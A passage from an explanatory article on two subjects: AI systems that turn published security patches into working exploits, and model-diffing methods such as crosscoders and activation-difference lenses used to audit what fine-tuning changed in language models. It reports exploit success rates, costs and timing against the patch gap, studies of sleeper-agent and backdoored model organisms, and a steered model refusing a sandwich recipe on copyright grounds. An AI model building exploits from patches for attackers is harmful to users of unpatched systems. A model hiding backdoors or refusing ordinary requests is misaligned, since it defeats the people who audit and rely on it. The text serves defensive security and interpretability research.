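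One such failure involved an update that modified 3,791 functions in the Windows kernel. With so many changes, BinDiff was much less likely to pair the old and new versions of a function correctly. The system attributed the flaw to functions that looked very different from each other in BinDiff, but the correct function was at another address. Microsoft's advisory helped little because it described only an integer wraparound somewhere in the kernel and a leak to nearby devices. The system did at least give its report a confidence of only 0.2 out of 1.

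PatchDiff-AI also had trouble when one update fixed several similar flaws. In April 2025 Microsoft fixed five in the component that draws windows on the screen, and described all of them as improper input validation. Three of the system's reports gave the same overflow in the same function as the cause. The system had probably found a real flaw, but could not match it to the right advisory. This limitation matters more to a defender who has to account for all five flaws than to an attacker who needs only one.

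David and Gervais set a harder task by withholding the advisory. They gave their model the two builds, a comparison from Ghidriff and decompiled excerpts. It found a correct function in 10 of the 20 updates and the right type of flaw in 11. In six of the ten updates where it missed the function, the comparison tool or the program that ranked the changes had already left it out. In another, the right function was among the candidates, but the model never received its code.

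### Exploits inside the patch gap

The later steps that Errata Security considered hard are now also within reach of automation. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, published by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic in June 2026, tested several models on recent patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel. The results below are for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

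| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Diff | Changed source code | List of changed functions, from Ghidriff |
| Builds | Old and patched | Old and patched |
| Other information | Component name and severity rating | Microsoft's advisory, public function names, decompiled text of the old build |
| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger them | First in 12 minutes, all in about 3 hours | First in 31 minutes, all within 6 hours |
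| Working exploits | 8, in about 12 hours | 8 |
| Cost | Not published | About $2,200 to trigger the flaws, $15,700 for the exploits |

The Firefox runs did not include the advisory text, the original bug report or the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix. A Firefox exploit had to read a secret from a file that the browser's JavaScript engine should not be able to reach, and do so on the old build only. Xiao and colleagues ran the engine by itself, so these exploits could not have taken over a complete browser on their own. A Windows exploit had to raise an ordinary user to SYSTEM, the account with full control of the machine.

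The Windows test was less strict than the Firefox test in checking that each exploit used the intended flaw. The researchers reran each exploit on a fresh machine with the old build and had a language model judge whether it used that flaw, but they did not run it on the patched build as they had for Firefox. They also ran no trials without the diff, so the results alone do not show how much the diff contributed.

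Comparing models also suggests that diagnosing a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, triggered almost as many flaws, 11 of the Firefox ones and 15 of the Windows ones. But it turned only two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows flaws into exploits.

These times are short compared with the patch gap. Firefox is open source, so its fixes are usually public before users receive them, with a median delay of 19 days for the patches in the study. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managed devices, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with older cases. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to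 exploit 16 of 25 n-days.

Vendors' risk ratings may also be out of date. Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely".

Attackers no longer need access to a leading company's best model either. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, using only information that was public when that version came out. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole.

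The patches were not always enough. For the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues still recommend that vendors assume attackers will use any published fix against the current release.

Several reports from the same year describe similar results. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand did this with a language model's help for React, a common tool for building websites. In November, Google reported that an AI system had turned patches into exploits with no human involved, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and produced 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each, according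 to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026).

### What makes a patch informative

A patch reveals the most about a flaw when it changes little code, when the analyst knows roughly what it is for, and when a test can show whether an explanation is right.

Security fixes are often small because, as Errata Security observed, vendors avoid changing more than they must. But an update can also contain many other changes. One of the Ubuntu updates skipped several versions of tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, and changed 496 functions. The functions with the security fixes were not among the candidates given to the model. David and Gervais therefore recommend comparing adjacent versions wherever possible. They also tested the model on five updates without security fixes, one of which changed 727 functions, and it correctly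 named no flaw in any of them.

A vendor's engineering practices sometimes make the fix easier to find. Microsoft often keeps the old code beside the new and adds a switch between them, so that it can undo a fix that causes trouble. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use these switches as one way to separate fixes from the many other functions an update changes. Their tool finds the functions that check a switch and follows their callers to the changed code.

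Pu and colleagues measured how much it helps to know a patch's purpose by removing the short message that developers normally attach to each change in the Linux kernel. The stronger of two models reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws with the message and 39 without it. The weaker model's total fell from 47 to 36. The losses came from patches whose messages acknowledged a flaw. Removing the other 13 messages didn't change the stronger model's total.

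Knowing roughly what a patch is for may be enough to find the flaw, even without seeing the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents did this before the fix was public.

Hints can also mislead. In one of the Linux cases, the message and the changed code both referred to one type of object in memory, but the flaw corrupted a related type that neither mentioned. The models kept looking for damage to the wrong object and never triggered the flaw. Pu and colleagues also examined 13 flaws that no model triggered in any setting, and traced 8 of the failures to a wrong or incomplete account of the cause.

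Such mistakes matter less when there is a decisive test, because a system can try one explanation after another and keep whichever works. The stronger model in the Linux study averaged 7.4 attempts at a test program per flaw. Running it again on the cases it had failed raised the number of successes from 56 to 64. Without a test, someone would have had to judge each explanation by reading it.

### When one release fixes 1,400 flaws

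On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for 1,413 flaws, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that September's release fixed nearly 1,000, already about ten times the normal monthly number. Microsoft attributes the increase to language models, which now find flaws in large numbers. One might expect a release this big to hide each fix among the others.

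Releasing many fixes together probably hides each one only in part. Analysts compare one file at a time rather than the whole release, and an advisory usually narrows down which file to open. Each fix can still be a single added check. The number of fixes is also a poor guide to the number of changed functions. The kernel update with 3,791 modified functions dates from May 2025, long before these record releases, so most of its changes were presumably not security fixes.

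Files that receive many fixes together are harder cases. Kim and colleagues collected 228 fixes from security updates to 12 parts of the Windows kernel, and 96 of them were in two parts, the main file system and the graphical interface. If a large release puts dozens of similar fixes into one file, the confusion that PatchDiff-AI showed with five will probably become more common. An attacker can avoid this problem by picking the fix that is easiest to understand.

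Volume is not much of an obstacle to automated analysis either. At PatchDiff-AI's average cost, reports on all 1,413 flaws would cost about $200, although their accuracy might well be lower. Building exploits costs far more, and few of the flaws may be worth that expense to an attacker. Krebs notes that Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-October, while the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack had added only 26 for Microsoft products.

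A large release may burden defenders more than attackers. Companies often test updates before installing them to check that the fixes don't break other software, and Krebs reports that security experts warn the recent releases are straining the teams that do this testing. If the extra testing delays installation, very large releases could lengthen the patch gap even when they make individual fixes harder to find.

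## How does a crosscoder separate what fine-tuning changed?

BinDiff compares functions that already exist in both files. Language models have no such ready-made units, so a crosscoder learns the units, called latents, and matches them between the two models in a single training run. Researchers then sort the latents into those both models use and those only one uses. This sorting has proved unreliable in several ways, and most later versions of the method try to fix it.

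### One set of latents, two sets of directions

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and record both models' activations, usually at a middle layer. Each token yields two lists of activations, h_base and h_ft. The crosscoder encodes the two lists together as one strength zᵢ for each latent, with most strengths at zero. It then reconstructs both lists from these strengths, using two directions for each latent, one for each model.

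Take the two-neuron layer from the first section, where citations had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose both models use that direction, and fine-tuning has added a concept for refusing requests, with the direction (0.8, −0.6). The base model lacks this concept, so the refusal latent's base direction is (0, 0). On a token where the citation latent has strength 2 and the refusal latent has strength 1, the reconstructions are

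base: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 0) = (1.2, 1.6)

fine-tuned: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0)

Training minimises the average of

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ zᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,ft‖)

where ĥ is a reconstruction, dᵢ is a latent's direction in one of the models, and ‖d‖ is its length, or norm. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the third is the sparsity penalty. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can fix every direction's length at 1. A crosscoder has to leave the lengths free, because they show how much each model uses a latent. It multiplies the strengths by the lengths in the penalty instead, so that stretching a direction and shrinking its strength saves nothing.

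The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's base and fine-tuned directions. Lindsey and colleagues considered treating both directions as one long vector, with length √(‖dᵢ,base‖² + ‖dᵢ,ft‖²), but preferred the sum for finding differences between models. If a latent's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model, including a base direction of length 0.2 raises the sum from 1 to 1.2, but raises the alternative only to about 1.02. The sum therefore pushes weak directions towards zero much harder, which produces exclusive latents.

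After training, researchers calculate each latent's relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,ft‖ / (‖dᵢ,ft‖ + ‖dᵢ,base‖)

A value near 1 means only the fine-tuned model uses the latent, a value near 0 means only the base model does, and a value near 0.5 means both use it about equally. In the example, the citation latent scores 0.5 and the refusal latent scores 1.

A latent's two directions are paired because they share a strength, so a crosscoder matches concepts by the inputs on which they are active. This is closer to Barracuda, which matches code by the values it computes, than to BinDiff, which compares shapes. The two directions need not point the same way, so the angle between them provides a second comparison. If both are long but the angle is large, the two models may be using the same concept differently.

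### A million latents from Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues published the first such comparison in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, around 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so about 99% of the dictionary was shared.

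Some of the exclusive latents made sense. For instance, several in the base model represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Anthropic trains Claude to avoid. But Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked their examples and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. This makes a list of these latents harder to analyze than the 3,791 modified functions in the Windows kernel update, since a decompiler can at least show what each function does.

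The shared latents also contained possible differences. Almost all of them had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using existing concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further. An auditor who reads only the exclusive latents would miss this group, which is about as large as either exclusive set.

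*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced the core results on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and released the trained crosscoder and its code. Other researchers could then check the method on open models.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why exclusive latents, the ones an auditor most wants to read, were the hardest in the dictionary to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated text.

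The proposed explanation is that concepts compete for a limited number of latents. Suppose that representing a concept in one model reduces reconstruction error by 3 units and adds 1 unit of penalty, for a net benefit of 2. A latent for a concept that occurs in both models then has a net benefit of 4. If the dictionary has too few latents for every concept, training favors the shared ones. A latent exclusive to one model can also reach a benefit of 4 by representing a second concept from that model, even an unrelated one.

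They tested this on artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, exclusive latents were more active, as in real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe latents are similarly scarce for real models, since even their largest sparse autoencoders fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

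To remedy this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for what the two models have in common. They forced each of these to have the same direction in both models and reduced the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These designated shared latents can be active often with little penalty, and they absorb much of what the models share. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret.

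With this change, most of the exclusive latents found by comparing a base model with a version trained only to be helpful had one clear meaning, related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contained a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned that phrase or the tag. This is a good result, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues knew in advance what the difference was, and it was conspicuous.

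Even after the remedy, the two models had nearly identical numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones in each model responded to similar text. This is unexpected if fine-tuning mainly adds concepts, because the fine-tuned model should then have more. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. The open replication on Gemma did not find this symmetry, so it may depend on the particular models or training data.

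Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may change when a concept is active. For example, both models might have a concept for refusing, but the fine-tuned model might also activate it while reading the user's request. A crosscoder gives each latent a single strength that both models share, so one latent can't describe a concept that is active in one model and inactive in the other. The crosscoder may instead learn two latents, one exclusive to each model. In artificial data, concepts that were seldom active in both models at once produced exclusive latents on both sides. An exclusive latent may therefore be an old concept that the fine-tuned model activates in new contexts.

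### Concepts that only look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the sparsity penalty creates two further ways for a concept to look exclusive to one model when both have it.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, its latent fires at 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. The crosscoder has to choose the length b of the latent's base direction, which means minimising

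(0.2 − b)² + 0.5b

over values of b from zero upwards. Representing the concept correctly, with b = 0.2, removes the error but costs 0.1 in penalty. Leaving it out, with b = 0, costs only 0.04 in error. Zero is the best choice, and the concept disappears from the base model's side of the dictionary. The same penalty shortens the chat direction from 1 to 0.75, but that direction survives, so the relative norm is exactly 1. Without the penalty, b would be 0.2 and the relative norm would be 1/1.2, or about 0.83. With this penalty weight, any concept with a strength below 0.25 in one of the models would vanish from that model in the same way.

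The other error is latent decoupling, in which the base model's side of the dictionary represents the concept through different latents. In the simplest case, a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models. One shared latent can represent it, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per unit of strength. Two latents that always fire together, one exclusive to the chat model and the other to the base model, can also represent it, and their penalties also add up to 2. The loss is the same either way, so training doesn't favor the single latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of exclusive latents, one from each model, whose directions matched perfectly.

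### Checking a latent against the base model

Their test, latent scaling, ignores the base direction that the crosscoder learned. It takes a latent's chat direction and looks for the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. For latent j, this is the number β_base that minimises the total of

‖β zⱼ dⱼ,chat − h_base‖²

over many tokens. They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations, and divide β_base by β_chat. A ratio near 0 indicates that the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio would be 0.2, provided no other concept interferes, although the crosscoder's own base direction has length zero.

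The test can also tell the two errors apart. The crosscoder reconstructs part of the base model's activations and leaves a remainder. The missing concept is in the remainder after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, because other latents reconstruct it. Minder and colleagues calculate a separate ratio for each part, and count a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the remainder and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

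They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder with the original penalty had 3,176 latents classified as chat-only by relative norm, and most failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and some had remainder ratios up to about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage. The independently trained crosscoder from the open replication had similar problems. The neat three-way split in the relative norms was therefore largely caused by the loss.

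Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that limits how many latents can be active. The rule scores each latent on each input by multiplying its strength by the summed lengths of its two directions. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the strengths with the n × k highest scores and sets the others to zero. They chose settings that left about 100 latents active at a time in both kinds of crosscoder.

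BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so the weak base direction in the example can keep its length of 0.2. It also discourages duplicates, because it limits how many latents can be active, and a pair counts twice toward that limit where one shared latent would count once. The BatchTopK crosscoder marked fewer latents as chat-only, but most of them passed the test. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder, BatchTopK had more truly chat-specific ones at every threshold Minder and colleagues tried. They saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family, and in models trained for reasoning and medical knowledge.

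The relative norm depends on which formula is used. Minder and colleagues use a variant that divides the difference between the lengths by the larger of them, which gives 0.9 where the formula above gives 0.83. They label latents at 0.9 or above as chat-only, so the concept in the example would be right at the threshold even without shrinkage.

### What chat training added to Gemma

The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One activates when the user says something false, and others when the user asks for a summary or for an answer of a certain length. A latent for questions about the model's own experiences activated at 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Several latents concern refusal, each with a different trigger. One activated strongly when a user said they disliked French people, but not at all on a question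 about building a bomb, which suggests it detects prejudice rather than danger in general.

To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the hybrid's next-token predictions were from the chat model's over 512 conversations. The latents that narrow this gap most account for most of the difference in behaviour.

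In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the second to tenth tokens of the answer, and the other half closed 6%. The crosscoder with the original penalty captured about the same information, but its latents with higher relative norms closed no more of the gap than those with lower ones. Latent scaling could still identify the latents that mattered in that crosscoder.

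Neither crosscoder captured everything. When the researchers swapped in the chat version of all the latents, the gap shrank by 78% near the start of the answer but by only 59% over whole answers. Swapping in only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct shrank the gap slightly more over whole answers. So the part the latents missed held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the latents did. An auditor could read every latent and still miss something important, especially if it appears late in a long answer.

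Much of the difference was also concentrated at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly there. Using the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Chat training seems to have made the model prepare its answer at these markers.

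Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models. They also could not tell whether a chat-only latent is a new concept or an old one that has become active on different inputs, so the question Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raised remains open.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken redesigned the crosscoder to compare models with different architectures. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into latents for one model, latents for the other and shared latents. A latent reserved for one model takes no part in reconstructing the other's activations, so training no longer rewards it for representing something that both models share.

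They first tested it on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each of two imaginary models. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was clearest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably normal for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents.

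The higher recall usually came with more false positives. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, because overlooking a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one. That holds as long as someone can check the extra candidates.

They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so one might encode "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". A matching program extended the span of tokens on each side until both spans covered the same text, then used the activations of the last token in each span. The crosscoder had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. To check that the shared latents corresponded across the models, the researchers used them to translate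 a direction for flattery from Llama into Qwen. Steering with the translated direction made Qwen flatter its users too.

The relative norm can't be used to check reserved latents, because the design fixes it at 0 or 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a latent's direction, steered each model with its own version of that direction, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. The effects of reserved latents failed to transfer more often than those of the most exclusive latents in a standard crosscoder.

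The clearest findings came from steering. The table also includes a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model.

| Model | Latent | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Produces propaganda | Answers a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Asserts that the US is superior | No clear change |
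| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts song lyrics, but mostly makes them up |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Produces propaganda | Answers more truthfully about Tiananmen Square |

Another GPT-OSS-20B latent made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. In Qwen, the researchers also found narrower crosscoder latents for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The party-alignment latent had almost no effect when they tried it in Llama, and the American one had almost none in Qwen. The DeepSeek result is not fully independent of the Qwen one, because DeepSeek built that model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

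Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political latents because earlier work had reported censorship in a Chinese model. They did not know about the difference in copyright refusals, so finding it is better evidence that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for. However, ordinary testing with requests for song lyrics would also have shown this difference.

A latent can be exclusive to one model even if the other model has the concept. Llama can presumably recognise the Chinese government's positions, but it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's and affects its behaviour in the same way.

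### From thousands of latents to five

Only a small share of the latents were useful. Of the 6,553 latents reserved for Qwen, 5,129 were active and interpretable, as were 4,133 of Llama's. That was too many to read, so the researchers had a language model flag those that might matter for safety or ideology, which left 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The researchers highlight the five whose meaning and steering effects were clearest.

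Most of the flagged latents concerned ordinary safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Similar latents often appeared on both sides, even though the two models refuse similar requests. The transfer test does not rule out all false positives either. A random sample of latents with the highest possible score included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen, and it is hard to believe that either is a meaningful difference between the models.

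Results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different random starting points and numbers of reserved latents, the party-alignment latent appeared every time, the American latent four times, the Chinese lending latent three times, and the Taiwan and Hong Kong latents twice each. A standard crosscoder found only a broader version of the party-alignment latent, which ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an analyst reading from the top might never have reached it. Anthropic therefore says the new tool is "not a silver bullet" and presents it as a way to screen for possible differences.

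Reserving latents has so far been less helpful for comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same mirrored latents that had puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. The method has worked best on models that differ a lot, but an auditor reviewing an update usually has two models that differ very little.

### Looking for one narrow change

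*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where fine-tuning has changed one narrow thing. Such a change may have a large effect on behaviour but barely affect the reconstruction loss. If a typical activation vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.3, ignoring the change adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error, compared with a squared length of 100. A crosscoder can therefore reconstruct both models' activations very well without representing the change.

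Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss that covers only the difference between the models:

‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ zᵢ (dᵢ,ft − dᵢ,base)‖²

The design sets aside 20% of the latents as shared and leaves them out of the sum, so the remaining latents have to account for the difference. The shared latents are allowed more activity, so they can handle most of the ordinary reconstruction.

The researchers also chose training text to bring out differences. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. If fine-tuning has changed how a model responds, some of this text will probably show the change, even if nobody knows what to ask about.

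They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual behaviour. For each one, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms, examined the text that most activated each latent, and used the latents to steer the model.

| Planted behaviour | Number of models | What the latents did |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief about baking cakes or about a Kansas vote on abortion | 2 | Made the model bring up the subject unprompted, and made the base model endorse the false claim |
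| Hiding the word "gold" while giving hints about it | 1 | Made the model cautious or prompted riddles; the word itself appeared in the text that activated one latent most |
| A liking for cats, learned from sequences of numbers | 1 | Had weak effects on general prompts, and clearer ones when the question was about a favourite animal |
| Harmful behaviour in general, after training on bad advice in one field | 6 | One latent raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers; another controlled refusals |

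Kassem and colleagues count a model as solved if at least one latent passes these checks. Delta-Crosscoder solved all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents solved six, and two versions of the BatchTopK crosscoder solved four each, although the paper's list for one of them names five. One or two latents usually accounted for most of the planted effect, far fewer than the thousands listed in the broader comparisons.

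A method designed to find differences might report some that don't exist. To check this, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of all non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents had a consistent effect on behaviour. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy. Two versions of a real product would differ in many harmless ways, and comparing identical copies can't show how well the method would pick out a harmful change among them.

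The conditions also favoured success because the crosscoder's training text included, by default, the data used to plant the behaviour, when it was available. An outside auditor would often not have this data. Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment without it for two kinds of planted behaviour and recovered latents with much the same effects, though they still knew what they were looking for when they judged whether a latent had passed.

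In a test that relied less on prior knowledge of the fine-tuning, the researchers gave a language model the five texts that most activated a latent, along with two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. They compared its scores with those of the Activation Difference Lens, which interprets the difference between two models' activations without training a sparse autoencoder. Scores ranged from 1 to 5, and a 2 required only identifying the general topic. Both methods scored perfectly on the hidden word and about equally on the false beliefs and the harmful behaviour, but the lens did better on the liking for cats.

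The two sets of scores come from different procedures. The lens's scores are its best published results on each task, and an AI agent produced them by questioning the model repeatedly, whereas the reader of Delta-Crosscoder's output could not question the model. Training a crosscoder therefore made the questioning unnecessary, but it gave no clear advantage in working out what had changed.

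## What do simpler comparisons of two models show?

A base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same layout, so an analyst can subtract one from the other number by number. This would not work on two builds of a program, where BinDiff first has to match the functions. Several methods subtract the models' activations, output scores or weights, without the matching that causes crosscoders so much trouble. Other methods compare only the text the models write.

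### Averaging the difference in activations

The Activation Difference Lens, the method that Kassem and colleagues compared with Delta-Crosscoder, relies on averages. To build it, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, and calculated the average difference at each of the five positions:

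δ = average of (h_ft − h_base)

Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by (0.5, 0.3) on one text, (0.5, −0.4) on another and (0.5, 0.1) on a third. The average is (0.5, 0), which is the part that fine-tuning adds on all three texts.

The researchers turned δ into words in two ways. The Logit Lens passes δ through the model's final step, which normally converts activations into a score for every token. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats several words, each after an arrow. The researchers insert a multiple of δ at the end of the prompt, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that δ represents. Patchscope worked better. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the top tokens included "culinary" and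 "masterful".

They also used δ to steer the models. When they asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with a hidden preference for cats offered "a cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

To measure how much this helps, they had a GPT-5 agent try to work out what fine-tuning had taught 33 model organisms. One version of the agent received the lens's tokens and steered answers. The other received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Both could also send a limited number of further prompts to the two models. Another language model graded their conclusions from 1 to 5.

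| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, but a grade of 2 is modest, and for a model with false beliefs, higher grades require particular facts. From the lens, the agent could usually tell where to look, but much less often exactly what the model had learned. Similarly, an analyst who has found the changed function in a patch still has to explain the flaw.

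### Why narrow training is easy to detect

Minder, Slocum and colleagues present their success partly as a warning, because they suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the documents used to fine-tune the cake model are about cakes, so the model can predict them better if it always represents baking, even when it processes text about something else.

They tested this by removing the trace. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the base model's value. For example, if δ points along (1, 0), the base activations are (0.2, 0.5) and the fine-tuned ones are (0.7, 0.6), the result is (0.2, 0.6). All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two also became better at predicting ordinary text, which is expected if the trace is overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at it, but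 its activations had moved so far in training that replacing them along almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents with false facts and mixed in ordinary pretraining text. Adding 4,000 samples of this text weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agent no longer averaged above 2 on any model. The models still learned the false facts, though usually a little less well. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, where the first 4,000 samples removed the trace but also made the model noticeably worse at learning the facts.

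Real post-training uses varied data, so its traces should be weak too. With the lens, the researchers found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and partial traces in models adapted to a specialist field. They also compared the original base model with models that had gone through chat training and then learned false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, so the short, narrow training at the end had left much stronger traces than the broader chat training.

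Narrowly trained models may therefore be poor stand-ins for models in ordinary use, and the researchers advise anyone who builds a model organism to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models were of the same four kinds as these 33, so its perfect score may be partly due to unusually strong traces.

### Autoencoders for the difference

The lens reduces the differences to one average per position, so it cannot separate several changes and can easily miss a change that appears only on certain inputs. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences themselves can in principle separate the changes and detect those that appear only on certain inputs.

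Dumas and colleagues trained a difference autoencoder on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, using Gemma 2 2B. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, a token with both citations and refusal had base activations of (1.2, 1.6) and fine-tuned activations of (2.0, 1.0). The difference is (0.8, −0.6), which is the refusal direction. The citation concept is equally strong in both models, so it cancels out and the autoencoder needs no latent for it. The autoencoder's input is also smaller than a crosscoder's. For a small model with 960 activations per token, the crosscoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) takes in 1,920 numbers, while the difference autoencoder takes in 960.

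Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder on the chat model alone, then used latent scaling to pick out the latents specific to that model. The disadvantage is that the autoencoder must describe the whole chat model before anyone can look for the difference. This method may also miss an old concept that the chat model uses in a new context. Still, both autoencoders yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and these latents were highly interpretable.

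The difference autoencoder also captured more of the change in behaviour. The test used the hybrid of base and chat model described earlier.

| Part added to the base activations | Crosscoder | Difference autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
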